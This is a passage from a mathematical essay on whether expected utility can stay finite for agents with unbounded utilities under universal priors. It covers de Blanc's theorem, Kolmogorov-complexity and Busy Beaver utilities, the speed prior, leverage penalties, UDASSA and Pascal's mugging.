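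The result is false without them, even for binary percepts. For a counterexample, we number the programs and the percepts from 0. Say that a match has occurred by step n if, for some i up to n, program i stops on input i within n steps and outputs the percept $x_i$. Let the utility be the first step by which a match has occurred.

Every computable sequence has a match. If program e generates the sequence, it returns $x_i$ on every input i, so it returns $x_e$ on input e. A program can therefore calculate the utility of any computable sequence by waiting for the match.

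But the utility has no upper limit. For any n, we can run each program from 0 to n on its own number for n steps, and choose the corresponding percept to differ from the program's output, if there is one. We can always do this because a program has at most one output on a given input and there are two possible percepts. Continuing the string with 0s forever gives a computable sequence with a utility above n.

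Some sequences never have a match. For example, let $x_i$ be 1 if program i returns 0 on input i, and 0 otherwise. No program can generate this sequence. If we give all such sequences a utility of 0, the theorem applies, and before the first percept every policy has an expected utility of plus infinity. So even if a program can calculate the utility of everything a computable world could ever show the agent, the utility may still be unbounded. (The construction is a version of one that Kleene used to show that a computable tree can have infinite branches but no computable one.)

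### Utilities that depend on more than percepts

De Blanc assumes that utility depends on percepts alone, which he says is perhaps his most philosophically questionable assumption. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perception of their family and friends, rather than about their family and friends. His theorem doesn't cover an agent that cares about the world itself, though he thinks the argument might extend to some utilities of that kind.

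Alex Mennen raised the same objection in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*. Letting utility also depend on the agent's actions doesn't fully answer it, because utility still doesn't depend on what happens outside the agent's view. Mennen proposed defining utility on the program that the world runs on. He noted that the expected utility might not converge if this utility is unbounded, and assumed a bounded utility for the rest of his post.

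Kaarel Hänni sketches an argument that it would indeed diverge, in an unfinished note called *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*. He considers a universe that runs on a program of the following kind:

1. The program reproduces every observation the agent has made so far, from a list in its text.
2. It takes a number m, also from its text, and calculates m↑↑↑m.
3. It simulates one long, happy human life that many times.

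The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s, built like the earlier tower of 2s but 7,625,597,484,987 levels high.

If the utility is proportional to the number of happy lives, it grows with m far faster than the program's probability shrinks. Hänni estimates the program's length as C + log m bits, where C is a constant, which gives it a weight of $2^{-C}/m$. The self-delimiting code for m used earlier would give a weight of about $2^{-C}/m^2$, which doesn't change the result. The agent's decisions don't affect how many lives the program simulates, so the expected utility diverges for every decision.

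Having finitely many percepts no longer prevents the agent's expected utility from diverging. An agent with a single one-bit sensor can still consider worlds with any number of lives in them, because its utility is not a function of the sensor's readings.

Compactness would apply again if utility were a computable function of an infinite string of bits describing the whole world, a view Demski argues against. The number of happy lives isn't such a function, because more lives could follow any finite part of the string. But the finite part does guarantee a minimum if nothing later can lower the total. If suffering counts against happiness, there is no such guarantee, since later suffering could outweigh any number of happy lives. Hänni's example still works in that case, because we can read the program's text and see that the simulation contains nothing else.

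Hänni's first version makes two substantial assumptions. The first is that the machine has a workspace, whose calculations are not part of the real universe, and a separate part that does belong to the real universe. He admits that this may be a weird metaphysical claim. The second is total utilitarianism, which counts the same experience again each time the machine runs it.

Hänni thinks we can probably drop the workspace, because calculating a large number shouldn't much affect a universe's value even if the calculation is real. That seems right for plain arithmetic. To drop total utilitarianism, he needs only that some universes have provably large utilities. The program could then search for such a universe and run it. But with both changes, the search itself may create a great deal of suffering if it has to simulate universes to evaluate them and its calculations are real. Hänni recognizes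 this problem and says the program would need a safe way to prove that a universe has high utility.

He also lists cached lives as an open issue. A machine could simulate a life once, store the result and look it up for every later copy, and it isn't clear whether each lookup creates another life. Someone who thinks exact copies add no value would reject the original example. There are only finitely many distinct simulations of a given size, so for that person utility could be unbounded only if longer or larger simulations could be worth more without limit.

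Hänni also considers a reply based on the self-sampling assumption, under which an agent reasons as if it were chosen at random from all the observers in its world. In a world with n observers, the agent's chance of being the one with its particular past is about 1/n, which could cancel a utility that grows in proportion to n. Hänni worries that this works only if moral worth depends on being an agent. Otherwise, a program's world could contain ever more beings whose welfare matters but who don't count as observers, without lowering that chance.

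## Can a utility grow slowly enough to have a finite average?

A slow-growing utility can give the St Petersburg game a finite average. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that the value of money grows as the logarithm of the amount. A prize of $2^n$ coins is then worth n, and the average is 2. But a universal prior includes games with much larger prizes, and no computable unbounded utility grows slowly enough for all of them.

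### Slower and slower functions

One extreme candidate is the iterated logarithm, log* n, which counts how many times we have to take the logarithm of n before the result is at most 1. For example, log* 16 is 3, because the successive logarithms are 4, 2 and 1. Every number from 65,537 up to $2^{65,536}$, which has 19,729 digits, has an iterated logarithm of 5.

This utility still has an infinite average. The iterated logarithm of a tower of h twos is h, so a program that prints a tower of $2^{2^m}$ twos has a utility of $2^{2^m}$. The program is about c + 2 log m bits long, so its term in the expected utility is about $2^{-c} \times 2^{2^m}/m^2$. A utility equal to the number printed gives the same terms with a different c.

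If an unbounded computable utility grows even more slowly, the search program described earlier finds a larger number, so the average still diverges. Only an uncomputable utility could be unbounded and have a finite average.

### Utility equal to Kolmogorov complexity

An uncomputable utility can still lack a finite average, because de Blanc's 2007 theorem covers every utility whose absolute value stays above some unbounded computable function. Kolmogorov complexity has no such lower bound. If it did, a short program could use the bound to find and print a number far too complex for a program that short to print. The same argument shows that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity.

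In the 2009 paper, de Blanc suggests avoiding divergence by setting the utility of a percept sequence equal to its Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of an infinite sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. He writes that this utility is unbounded but every policy has a finite expected utility. He gives no proof, and whether he is right depends on the prior.

He is right about the sample prior in his paper, which gives the i-th program a weight of $2^{-i}$. Suppose that the agent follows a computable policy in the environment that program i computes. We can generate the percepts by running the policy and program i against each other. This takes about 2 log i bits to specify i, plus a fixed number of bits c for the policy and the instructions. The expected utility is therefore at most

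$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i}\,(c + 2\log i) \approx c + 1.5,$$

before we rescale the weights to exclude partial functions and refuted environments. Rescaling divides the sum by a fixed positive number, so it stays finite. The policy does have to be computable. If the agent's actions form an uncomputable sequence and the environment repeats them back, no program generates the percepts, and their complexity is infinite.

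But this prior penalises long programs heavily. It gives a 20-bit program, whose number is roughly a million, a weight of about $2^{-1,000,000}$ instead of the usual $2^{-20}$. De Blanc's claim is false with the usual weights.

### The entropy of the universal distribution

Suppose the prior gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. For every number n, the agent has to consider an environment that repeats the known past, returns n as the next percept, and then returns 0 forever. Its program is only a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest program for n, so its weight is at least a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$. The complexity of the whole percept sequence is at least K(n) minus a constant. So the expected utility of every policy is infinite if the sum

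$$\sum_n 2^{-K(n)}\, K(n)$$

is infinite.

This sum is the Shannon entropy of the weights $2^{-K(n)}$, because entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the outcome, and −log $2^{-K(n)}$ is K(n). *Infinite entropy of universal prior and its implications for our universe* (Leuenberger, 2025) points out that Li and Vitányi's textbook on Kolmogorov complexity includes an exercise to prove that the universal distribution has infinite entropy. *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* (Tadaki, 2008) gives a full proof.

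A short derivation starts from an upper limit on K(n). A program can store n by writing the number of its binary digits in the self-delimiting code used earlier, followed by the digits themselves. This takes at most log n + 2 log log n + C bits for some constant C, so

$$2^{-K(n)} \ge \frac{c}{n \log^2 n}, \qquad c = 2^{-C}.$$

The function $x2^{-x}$ decreases from x = 2 onwards, and at most two numbers have a complexity below 2. For all other n (apart from the first few, where log log n is negative or undefined), replacing K(n) with its upper limit can only make the term smaller. The term is therefore at least

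$$\frac{c}{n \log^2 n} \times \log n = \frac{c}{n \log n}.$$

There are $2^j$ numbers from $2^j$ up to $2^{j+1} - 1$, and each contributes at least $c/(2^{j+1}(j+1))$, so together they contribute at least $c/(2(j+1))$. Summing over all $j$ gives a multiple of $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \cdots$, which is infinite.

In de Blanc's proof, single hypotheses contribute terms of size 1 or more. Here no term exceeds 1/2 and the terms shrink to zero, but there are too many for their sum to converge. For each m, some programs calculate $k = 2^{2^m}$, read k further bits from their own text, and print those bits. Each has about c + 2 log m + k bits, where c is a new constant. There are $2^k$ such programs, one for each string of k bits, so their total weight is about $2^{-c}/m^2$. More than 99.9% of these strings have a complexity of at least k − 10, so the group contributes about $2^{-c} \times 2^{2^m}/m^2$.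 When utility was the number printed, the single program that prints $2^{2^m}$ contributed the same amount. If c is 100, the group for m = 7 adds about five million.

Using the logarithm of the complexity as the utility doesn't help either. Tadaki proves that the sum of $f(K(n))\,2^{-K(n)}$ is infinite for every computable function f that tends to infinity, as long as $f(x)2^{-x}$ eventually stops rising. Suppose that the sum were a finite number d, and let

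$$r(n) = \frac{f(K(n))\,2^{-K(n)}}{d}.$$

These values add up to 1. A program can approximate r(n) from below (except perhaps for finitely many n, which we can ignore), because its estimates of K(n) only fall, and $f(x)2^{-x}$ rises as x falls. So r is a lower semicomputable semimeasure. For any such semimeasure, some constant times $2^{-K(n)}$ is at least as large, because a program of fixed length can generate the semimeasure from coin flips. Then f(K(n)) could never exceed a fixed number, which is a contradiction, since K(n) has no upper limit.

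We could also make complexity computable by counting only programs that finish within a time limit $t$. De Blanc's theorem then rules out this time-bounded complexity, $K^t$, as a utility under a universal prior. *Entropy Measures vs. Algorithmic Information* (2009) proves that the distribution $c\,2^{-K^t(x)}$ has infinite entropy, so the sum diverges even if the weights use the same time limit.

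So a utility needs to have no unbounded computable lower bound to have a finite average, but that isn't sufficient.

### The inverse Busy Beaver utility

Kolmogorov complexity fails because it rewards outcomes for being random. Almost every number with a million binary digits has a complexity of nearly a million bits. But a program of about 109 bits can print the larger number $2^{2^{20}}$, if c is again 100. We can remove this reward by defining the utility of n as the complexity of the simplest number that is at least as large:

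$$L(n) = \min\{K(N) : N \ge n\}.$$

Every million-digit binary number then has a utility of at most about 109.

This utility is the inverse of a function like the Busy Beaver. *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (Andreev, 2017) compares several such functions. Let BP(k) be the largest number with complexity at most k bits. L(n) is the smallest k for which BP(k) is at least n. The same quantity appears in *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects* (2026) as a lower bound on the complexity of any model of n, because such a model must specify a number at least as large as n.

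L never decreases, and it is unbounded because only finitely many numbers have a complexity of at most any given k. It has no unbounded computable lower bound, since L(n) is never greater than K(n).

To show that its average is finite, we need to know how likely large values of L are. Let the probability of n be the total weight of the programs that print n and halt, and let T be the sum of these probabilities. As with the halting probability, for any j we can add up the weights of programs as they print numbers and halt, until the total reaches the value given by the first j binary digits of T. Let N be the largest number printed by then.

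The programs that haven't yet halted can add at most $2^{-j}$ to the total, so all numbers above N together have a probability of at most $2^{-j}$. We can calculate N from j digits, which a self-delimiting program can store in about j + 2 log j bits. So K(N) is at most j + 2 log j + c for some constant c. Any n whose utility exceeds this bound must be larger than N, because if n ≤ N, its utility is at most K(N).

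If we write k for j + 2 log j + c, the probability that L exceeds k is therefore at most

$$2^{-j} = 2^{c} j^2\, 2^{-k} \le 2^{c} k^2\, 2^{-k}.$$

Rounding k to a whole number changes only the constant factor. In Andreev's notation, BP′(j) is the point beyond which the numbers have a total probability below $2^{-j}$. By this argument, BP′(j) is at most BP(j + 2 log j + c), up to such constants.

If a utility takes only the values 0, 1, 2 and so on, its expected value is the sum over all $k \ge 0$ of the probability that it exceeds $k$. For L, this is at most 1 plus a constant times the sum of $k^2/2^k$. That last sum is 6, so the expected value of L is finite.

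The bound is nearly exact. The number BP(k) + 1 has complexity at most k plus a constant, and its utility L is above k. The probability that L exceeds k is therefore at least a constant times $2^{-k}$. The utility $2^{L/2}$ still has a finite average, but $2^L$ does not, because it doubles each time L rises by 1, which cancels the fall in probability.

The result also holds for the agents described earlier. In the one-step case, the probability that a random program returns n on a given input is at most a constant times the probability of n used above. Rescaling to exclude partial functions and refuted hypotheses changes this bound only by another constant factor, so every input has a finite expected utility. For an agent that receives one bit at a time, we can define the utility as L applied to the time of the first 1, or 0 if no 1 ever arrives. Every computable policy then has a finite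 expected utility. If the utility were the time itself, every policy would have an expected utility of plus infinity until the first 1 arrived.

This requires the prior to give large outcomes at most a constant times their universal probability. De Blanc's assumptions set only a minimum for the probability of each hypothesis, so they allow a prior with so much weight on large outcomes that even L has an infinite average.

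### An agent that barely cares about large numbers

An agent with the utility L would see little difference between outcomes that people can describe. Suppose the program for a tower of m twos also takes about 100 + 2 log m bits. A tower of a million twos then has a utility of at most about 140. If the outcomes are numbers of happy lives, going from one life to that many raises the utility by less than 140.

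More generally, let g be any computable function that never decreases. Adding instructions for calculating g to the shortest program for N gives a program that prints g(N), so L(g(n)) is at most L(n) plus the length of those instructions. For example, suppose the agent has an outcome worth 120, and someone offers to replace the number n with a tower of n twos. If the instructions take 30 bits, the new outcome is worth at most 150. The agent would refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of the new outcome and a 50% chance of an outcome worth 10, because the gamble is worth at most 80, which is less than 120.

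The choice of programming language could matter more than these differences. Switching languages can change L by as much as the length of a translator between them, which may easily exceed 140 bits. This can't reverse the order of the outcomes, because L never decreases in any language, but it might change which gambles the agent chooses. The steeper utility $2^{L/2}$ would distinguish describable outcomes more sharply, but the same switch could multiply or divide its values by more than $2^{70}$.

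The agent also couldn't generally confirm that an outcome has a high utility. A program can approximate L, like K, only from above, so its estimate can only fall. *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009), a historical survey, describes a related limit that follows from Chaitin's incompleteness theorem. For any well-known mathematical theory, there is a level c such that the theory can't prove that any particular number has complexity above c, even though all but finitely many numbers do. Since L(n) is at most K(n), the theory also can't prove that any particular outcome has a utility above c.

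## Can a different prior keep the average finite?

A utility that grows slowly enough to have a finite average leaves the agent almost indifferent to large outcomes. We could instead keep the utility and change the probabilities. De Blanc's theorem assumes that every total computable function that fits the data has a positive probability, and that a program can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the number of any program for the function. An unbounded computable utility can have a finite average only if the prior violates at least one of these two assumptions.

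### Changing the reference machine

Switching to a programming language in which the programs with enormous prizes are longer would lower the weights of those hypotheses, but not enough to make an infinite total finite. Any switch of language changes each weight, and therefore the totals of the positive and negative terms, by at most a constant factor. Both of de Blanc's assumptions also still hold.

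No choice of machine can make an infinite average finite, but the machine does matter when the averages are finite. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers an agent that has two possible actions and cares only about the first m steps. It constructs a machine on which every policy has the same value, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. Every program on this machine begins with m extra bits, and the machine reverses the agent's t-th action whenever the t-th bit is 1. Since every combination of bits has the same weight, every sequence of actions leads to the same mixture of percepts.

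### Considering fewer worlds

De Blanc suggests that the agent might not need to consider every computable environment. For example, it could use a programming language in which the number of repetitions of each loop must be fixed before the loop starts. Every program in this language finishes, so a program can list all the functions the language can express, $g_0, g_1, g_2$ and so on. By the earlier diagonal argument, such a list always omits some total computable functions, so this proposal violates the assumption that the agent considers all of them.

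Restricting the prior to a smaller class of programs doesn't by itself keep the average finite. A loop that starts with 2 and squares it m times can still compute $2^{2^m}$, and the program takes only about c + 2 log m bits. If utility is the number returned and each program's weight is 2 to the minus its length, the average is still infinite. A smaller class helps only if its utilities grow more slowly than its probabilities shrink.

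We can force this by choosing the weights ourselves. For a computable utility U, let

$$w_i = \frac{2^{-(i+1)}}{1 + \max_{k \le i} |U(g_i(k))|}.$$

On any input k, each function $g_i$ with $i \ge k$ contributes at most $2^{-(i+1)}$ to the expected utility, and only finitely many functions come before $g_k$. The expected utility is therefore finite for every input, and it stays finite when the weights are divided by their total to get probabilities. Unlike the similar weights used earlier for all total functions, these are computable, because every function on the list always returns an answer.

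But these weights depend on the utility. Suppose one agent values the number that the world returns and another values its square. If a world's largest output is a billion, the first agent divides that world's weight by about $10^9$ and the second by about $10^{18}$. With the same evidence, the two agents assign very different probabilities to the same worlds only because they want different things. This is hard to defend if probabilities are meant to describe the world, though an agent might instead read them as degrees of caring.

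No computable choice of weights avoids the problem for every utility. For each number y, let i(y) be the place on the list of a function that returns the known results on tested inputs and y on all others. We can define a new utility

$$U'(y) = \frac{1}{w_{i(y)}}.$$

U′ is computable, and each of these functions contributes 1 to the average of U′ before rescaling. That average is therefore infinite, even though the same weights give a finite average for the utility they were built for.

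The restriction can also prevent the agent from learning the correct function. The world might compute $D(n) = g_n(n) + 1$, which isn't on the list. After testing inputs 0 to n, the agent can rule out the first n + 1 functions. However many inputs it tests, it will still have hypotheses left, but all of them will be wrong.

### Penalising long calculations

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which takes account of how long a program runs. He derived it from the postulate that the total probability of everything that takes longer than t steps to compute is inversely proportional to t.

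It uses a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase $i$, each program of $\ell \le i$ bits gets $2^{i-\ell}$ steps. For example, a 3-bit program that needs 16 steps first finishes in phase 7, when it gets $2^{7-3} = 16$ steps. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so Schmidhuber gives phase $i$ a weight of $2^{-i}$. Within a phase, a program of $\ell$ bits has its usual weight of $2^{-\ell}$.

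Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that up to a constant factor, this amounts to giving a program of $\ell$ bits that runs for t steps the weight $2^{-2\ell}/t$. The length counts twice, once through the phase and once within it. They also propose a simpler version with the weight

$$\frac{2^{-\ell}}{t}.$$

This version satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate, at least as an upper bound. If an output takes more than t steps to compute, every program for it has a weight below $2^{-\ell}/t$. The numbers $2^{-\ell}$ add up to at most 1, so all such outputs together have a probability of at most 1/t.

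Now suppose that each program prints one output and stops, and that the absolute value of its utility is never more than a constant a times the running time. The expected utility then has an absolute value of at most

$$\sum_p \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p)} \times a\,t(p) = a \sum_p 2^{-\ell(p)} \le a.$$

This covers some utilities that diverge under the usual universal prior. Hänni's program simulates m↑↑↑m happy lives. If each life takes at least one step to simulate, the running time is at least the number of lives, so each world contributes at most $2^{-\ell}$ to the expected number of lives. The logarithm of the number printed also has a finite average, because a program needs at least one step to print each binary digit.

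The number itself does not. The program that prints $2^{2^m}$ has to write a 1 followed by $2^m$ zeros. Suppose it takes about $2^m$ steps and c is again 100.

| m | Weight of the program | Term if utility is the number of digits | Term if utility is the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about $2^{-111}$ | about $2^{-105}$ | about $2^{-47}$ |
| 7 | about $2^{-113}$ | about $2^{-106}$ | about $2^{15}$ |
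| 8 | $2^{-114}$ | $2^{-106}$ | $2^{142}$ |

The running time grows exponentially with m, but the number grows doubly exponentially. Under Schmidhuber's original prior, which penalises length twice, the term for m = 7 is still tiny, but the term for m = 8 is $2^{36}$. Under the simpler version, the average of the square of the number of digits also diverges, because its terms are about $2^{-c} \times 2^m/m^2$.

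So the speed prior helps only if high utility takes a long time to produce. A program can display the expression 9^9^9^9 in a few steps, and if utility is the number this expression stands for, the penalty for running time barely reduces the program's contribution to the average.

The speed prior violates the assumption about the lower bound. Suppose a program could calculate a positive lower bound $\bar p(n)$ from every program number n. By the recursion theorem, some program e could calculate $\bar p(e)$ and then print a number with more than $1/\bar p(e)$ digits. Every program that prints this number takes more than $1/\bar p(e)$ steps, so their total weight is less than $\bar p(e)$, which is a contradiction. (Rescaling the weights changes only a constant.)

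Filan and colleagues prove that a program can calculate the speed prior of any given string to any desired relative precision, but the program has to start from the string. If it starts from the number of another program, it may have to run that program to find out what it prints, and the run may never end. Being able to calculate the prior also gives a general way to make the average infinite, which is to set the utility of each output to 1 divided by its speed prior. Each of the infinitely many outputs then contributes 1 to the average.

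### Worlds that keep running

The speed prior gives a program less weight the longer it runs. An agent that acts over time receives a world's output one percept at a time, and a program needs at least n steps to return n percepts. Under the simpler version of the prior, the total probability of receiving n or more percepts is therefore at most 1/n. If we read the missing probability as the chance that the interaction ends, the agent must expect its world to end, even if the world's program would run forever.

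This makes the condition on utility stricter. Suppose a program returns one percept per step and utility is the number of percepts the agent receives. The expected utility is the sum over n of the probability of receiving at least n percepts, so this program alone contributes a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which is infinite. If utility is instead the square root of the number of percepts, its average is finite, because the n-th percept adds at most $1/\sqrt{n}$ to the utility and arrives with probability at most 1/n.

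The speed prior predicts well when the world can be computed quickly. Filan and colleagues prove that if a program can generate a deterministic sequence in polynomial time (a number of steps below some fixed power of the sequence's length), the number of wrong predictions grows at most logarithmically. For random sequences whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, they prove that the simpler version's expected extra loss over n predictions is at most about $\sqrt{n \log n}$. Whether Schmidhuber's version does as well on random sequences is an open question.

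Neither version is practical. The known methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the simpler one, and no method can approximate either to a small relative error in polynomial time. If one could, we could use it to generate a sequence in polynomial time by always choosing the symbol that is less likely under the prior. A predictor based on the prior would be wrong at every step, but it can make only logarithmically many errors on a sequence generated in polynomial time.

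Adopting the speed prior to make the average finite also means accepting a strong assumption about the world. If two worlds have equally long programs and one program runs a trillion times longer, its world gets a trillionth of the weight. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) compares three priors as guides to whether further search will find a shorter description of some data, and calls the speed prior the most "conservative". Under the speed prior, the shortest description found so far is practically final, because the prior gives little probability to patterns that only a long calculation could reveal.

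### Penalising influence over others

Another proposal gives a world lower probability the more people the agent can affect in it. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty and credits Robin Hanson with the rationale that very few people can be in a unique position to affect many others.

Suppose that other people's decisions settle a person's fate at most ten times, and that at most ten people share the responsibility each time. In a population of Y people, there are at most 100Y pairs of a person and someone responsible for that person's fate. An agent responsible for N people accounts for N of these pairs, so there are at most 100Y/N such agents. A randomly chosen agent therefore has at most a 100/N chance of being one of them, which is the limit Yudkowsky gives.

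If a world has a program of $\ell$ bits and the agent can affect $N$ people in it, the penalty reduces the world's weight to about $2^{-\ell}/N$. If the agent can do each person at most $b$ units of good, the world contributes at most about $2^{-\ell} b$, and the sum over all worlds is finite. As with the speed prior, no program can calculate a positive lower bound for each world's weight. If one could, a world's program could calculate the bound $\beta$ on its own weight and then put more than $1/\beta$ people within the agent's reach, which would reduce the weight below $\beta$.

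The penalty for length is still necessary. If an agent gave a probability of 1/N to being able to save N people, for every N, each N would add one expected life and the total would be infinite. (The probabilities would also add up to infinity.)

The leverage penalty limits only the good that the agent can do. In Hänni's example, the agent has no influence over the simulated lives, so the penalty does not change that world's weight. The expected number of happy lives is still infinite, although the expected difference the agent's choice makes may be finite.

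### Disbelieving strong evidence

Yudkowsky's main worry is that the leverage penalty can outweigh any evidence. He imagines a stranger who offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros) for five dollars. The agent gives this a probability of about one in a googolplex and refuses. The stranger then opens a fiery portal in the sky, but the agent still doesn't believe him. To make the claim likely, the agent would need evidence that is a googolplex times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, or about $3 \times 10^{100}$ bits. At a megabit per second, its eyes take in about $3 \times 10^{15}$ bits in a century. Long before the evidence became strong enough, a more likely explanation would be that the agent's neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to fake it.

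In another of his examples, a physicist finds simple equations for dark energy that fit petabytes of data. The equations imply that our descendants could create a googolplex of people. People alive today could prevent this by destroying civilisation, so the agent has to reject the equations.

The problem doesn't arise for the universe as we know it. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could contain the equivalent of $10^{80}$ centuries of life and that its fate depends on the roughly $10^{11}$ humans who have ever lived. He puts the prior probability of being one of them at around $10^{-68}$. About 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome that prior, and looking around a room on Earth provides far more.

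The agent may act sensibly even in the case of the portal. Suppose the portal is a billion times more probable if the stranger is telling the truth than if he is lying. If he offers to save N lives, the agent's probability that he is telling the truth rises from 1/N to $10^9/N$, so paying saves a billion lives in expectation, whatever N is. The agent therefore pays, and its willingness to do so depends on the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the promise. Yudkowsky finds this a bit suspicious, because the agent pays while remaining practically certain that the stranger is lying.

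The dark-energy example seems weaker than he suggests. The agent can accept that the equations describe every telescope reading and add an exception that prevents our descendants from using dark energy for computation. If the exception takes a thousand bits to state, it lowers the weight by a factor of $2^{1,000}$, which is far less than a googolplex. The agent would make the same predictions about the telescopes as its colleague, but it would believe in an arbitrary exception to a simple law only because the law would otherwise make its actions too important.

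If something happened that Yudkowsky had assigned a probability of $10^{-100}$, he would conclude that he had probably miscalculated the probability, rather than mechanically update his prior. He admits that this is logically incoherent but considers it acceptable for a reasoner with limited computing power. He also describes this part of his proposal as formally underspecified, so it doesn't yet specify which prior to use.

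Philosophers call a similar response to extreme gambles dogmatic. The forum post *what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* considers it the most promising way to justify refusing to pay the mugger. But a finite expected utility can still be large, and the post concedes that some long shots may still be worth taking under a prior that penalises large effects.

If a stranger threatens to keep one person in pain for N years, a penalty based on the number of people would hardly reduce the probability, because only one person is affected. Yudkowsky says that we can apply the argument to causal nodes, the individual events in a network of causes and effects, instead of to people. The pain then consists of a great many events, and it's improbable that a randomly chosen event is the one that controls all the others.

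He suggests a picture of reality that would justify the combined penalty. Each possible world gets an amount of reality that depends on the length of its program. If the world contains N events, each event gets 1/N of that amount. This works directly for finite worlds, but an infinite world needs a different rule for dividing its amount.

### Weighting each experience by its own universal probability

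Program length can provide such a rule. *UD + ASSA* (Finney, 2005) combines the universal distribution with the assumption that you should think of your present moment of experience as randomly selected from all such moments. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed this theory and later gave it up for updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses its responses to all possible situations in advance.

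*Summary of UDASSA* treats each moment of experience as a string of bits and measures it by the probability that a random program prints that string. Finney suspects that for observers like us, most of this probability comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that finds the observer in it. Such a program is usually shorter than one that describes the observer's state directly.

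Let m(o) be the universal probability of an experience o, and v(o) its worth. The total worth of all experiences is then

$$\sum_o m(o)\,v(o).$$

The probabilities add up to at most 1, so if v(o) always lies between −b and b, the total does too.

In Hänni's example, the program for the universe takes about C + 2 log m bits and simulates N = m↑↑↑m lives. Locating one of them takes about log N more bits, so a typical life has a weight of about $2^{-C}/(m^2 N)$. N cancels when the weights of all N lives are added, which leaves a total of about $2^{-C}/m^2$, and the sum of these totals over m is finite.

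The proposal doesn't contradict de Blanc's theorem, which assumes unbounded utility. The prior can be an ordinary universal prior, with a positive probability for every computable world and a computable lower bound. But each experience is also weighted by how easy it is to find in its universe, and these weights sum to at most 1 within each universe. A universe's utility is therefore bounded, no matter how many lives it contains.

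Finney says that exact copies count, so an experience has more weight if a universe contains more copies of it. If every room in a row of N rooms has an address of the same length, copies in half the rooms have about half the row's weight. Once every room has a copy, making the row longer adds practically no weight. A total utilitarian can't accept this, because they think that twice as many happy lives are twice as good.

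The weights also favour people whose location is easy to describe. Suppose a universe has $2^{1,000}$ numbered rooms with a different person in each, and a person's room number is the shortest way to locate them. The first room's number takes a few bits, while a typical room's number takes about a thousand. The person in the first room therefore counts more than $2^{900}$ times as much as a typical occupant. A different reference machine could give this advantage to somebody else.

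The total is also infinite if minds can be arbitrarily large, the worth of a single experience has no upper limit, and a program can calculate that worth from a description of the experience. As with enormous numbers, short programs can then search for descriptions of experiences with enormous worth and print them.

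## Must utility be bounded, or can options be ranked without expected utilities?

An agent that keeps an ordinary universal prior and an unbounded computable utility has no finite expected utilities to compare, but may still be able to rank some options. For example, suppose a sweetened version of the St Petersburg game pays one unit more than the original for every sequence of flips. Both games have infinite expected utility, but the sweetened one is clearly better because it always pays more.

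### Averaging the difference

We could try averaging the difference between two options instead of averaging each option separately. To compare the inputs a and b, the agent would calculate

$$\sum_f p(f)\,\bigl(U(f(a)) - U(f(b))\bigr).$$

The philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed a rule of this kind in 2008 and called it relative expectation theory. The payoffs of the two St Petersburg games always differ by 1, so their average difference is 1. The rule also removes the infinities that come from de Blanc's recordings and from the simulated lives in Hänni's *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, because the agent's choice makes no difference in those worlds.

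But a universal prior also includes worlds where the prize depends on the choice. For each m ≥ 2, let $A_m$ be a world that returns $2^{2^m}$ if the agent picks a and 0 if it picks b, and let $B_m$ be the same world with a and b swapped. Suppose that utility equals the number returned and that the programs for both worlds are about c + 2 log m bits long. Then $A_m$ adds about $2^{-c} \times 2^{2^m}/m^2$ to the average of a's utility minus b's, and $B_m$ subtracts the same amount. The positive terms and the negative terms each sum to infinity, so the average difference is undefined.

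Cancelling each $A_m$ against $B_m$ gives one answer, but other groupings give different ones because the terms grow quickly (without the factor $2^{-c}$, the first three are 4, 28 and 4,096).

| How we group the worlds | Which choice is better within each group |
|---|---|
| $A_2$ with $B_2$, $A_3$ with $B_3$, and so on | neither |
| $A_2$ alone, $A_3$ with $B_2$, $A_4$ with $B_3$, and so on | a |
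| $B_2$ alone, $B_3$ with $A_2$, $B_4$ with $A_3$, and so on | b |

Even the tie in the first row depends on the programming language. If the programs for the first family are one bit longer, each $A_m$ has half the weight of $B_m$, and b is better in every group.

The same problem arises for every prior that meets de Blanc's assumption and every computable utility with no upper limit. For each n, we can adapt the program e from the short proof of his theorem. On input a, it returns an output worth at least $n/\bar p(e)$ more than some fixed output, and it returns that fixed output on every other untested input. It therefore adds at least n to the average difference between a and b. Swapping a and b gives a program that subtracts at least n, so the difference is undefined for any two untested inputs.

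### Pascal's mugging

In Pascal's mugging, a practical version of this problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2007, a stranger offers to save a vast number of lives, N, for five dollars. The agent thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, but without a leverage penalty, its probability for his claim falls far more slowly than N grows. For a large enough N, the expected number of lives saved is worth more than five dollars, so the agent pays. It will pay again when the next stranger names a larger number.

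If $a$ stands for paying, the worlds $A_m$ are those in which the stranger is honest. In the worlds $B_m$, someone saves the lives only if the agent refuses. An agent with a universal prior considers both kinds of world, including versions with far more lives than the stranger mentioned. So its calculation gives no answer, rather than favoring payment, and would give none even if the agent had never met the stranger.

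### A ticket with no fair price

Several theorems show that if utility is unbounded, no ranking of options can meet certain basic requirements, even a ranking that doesn't use expected utilities.

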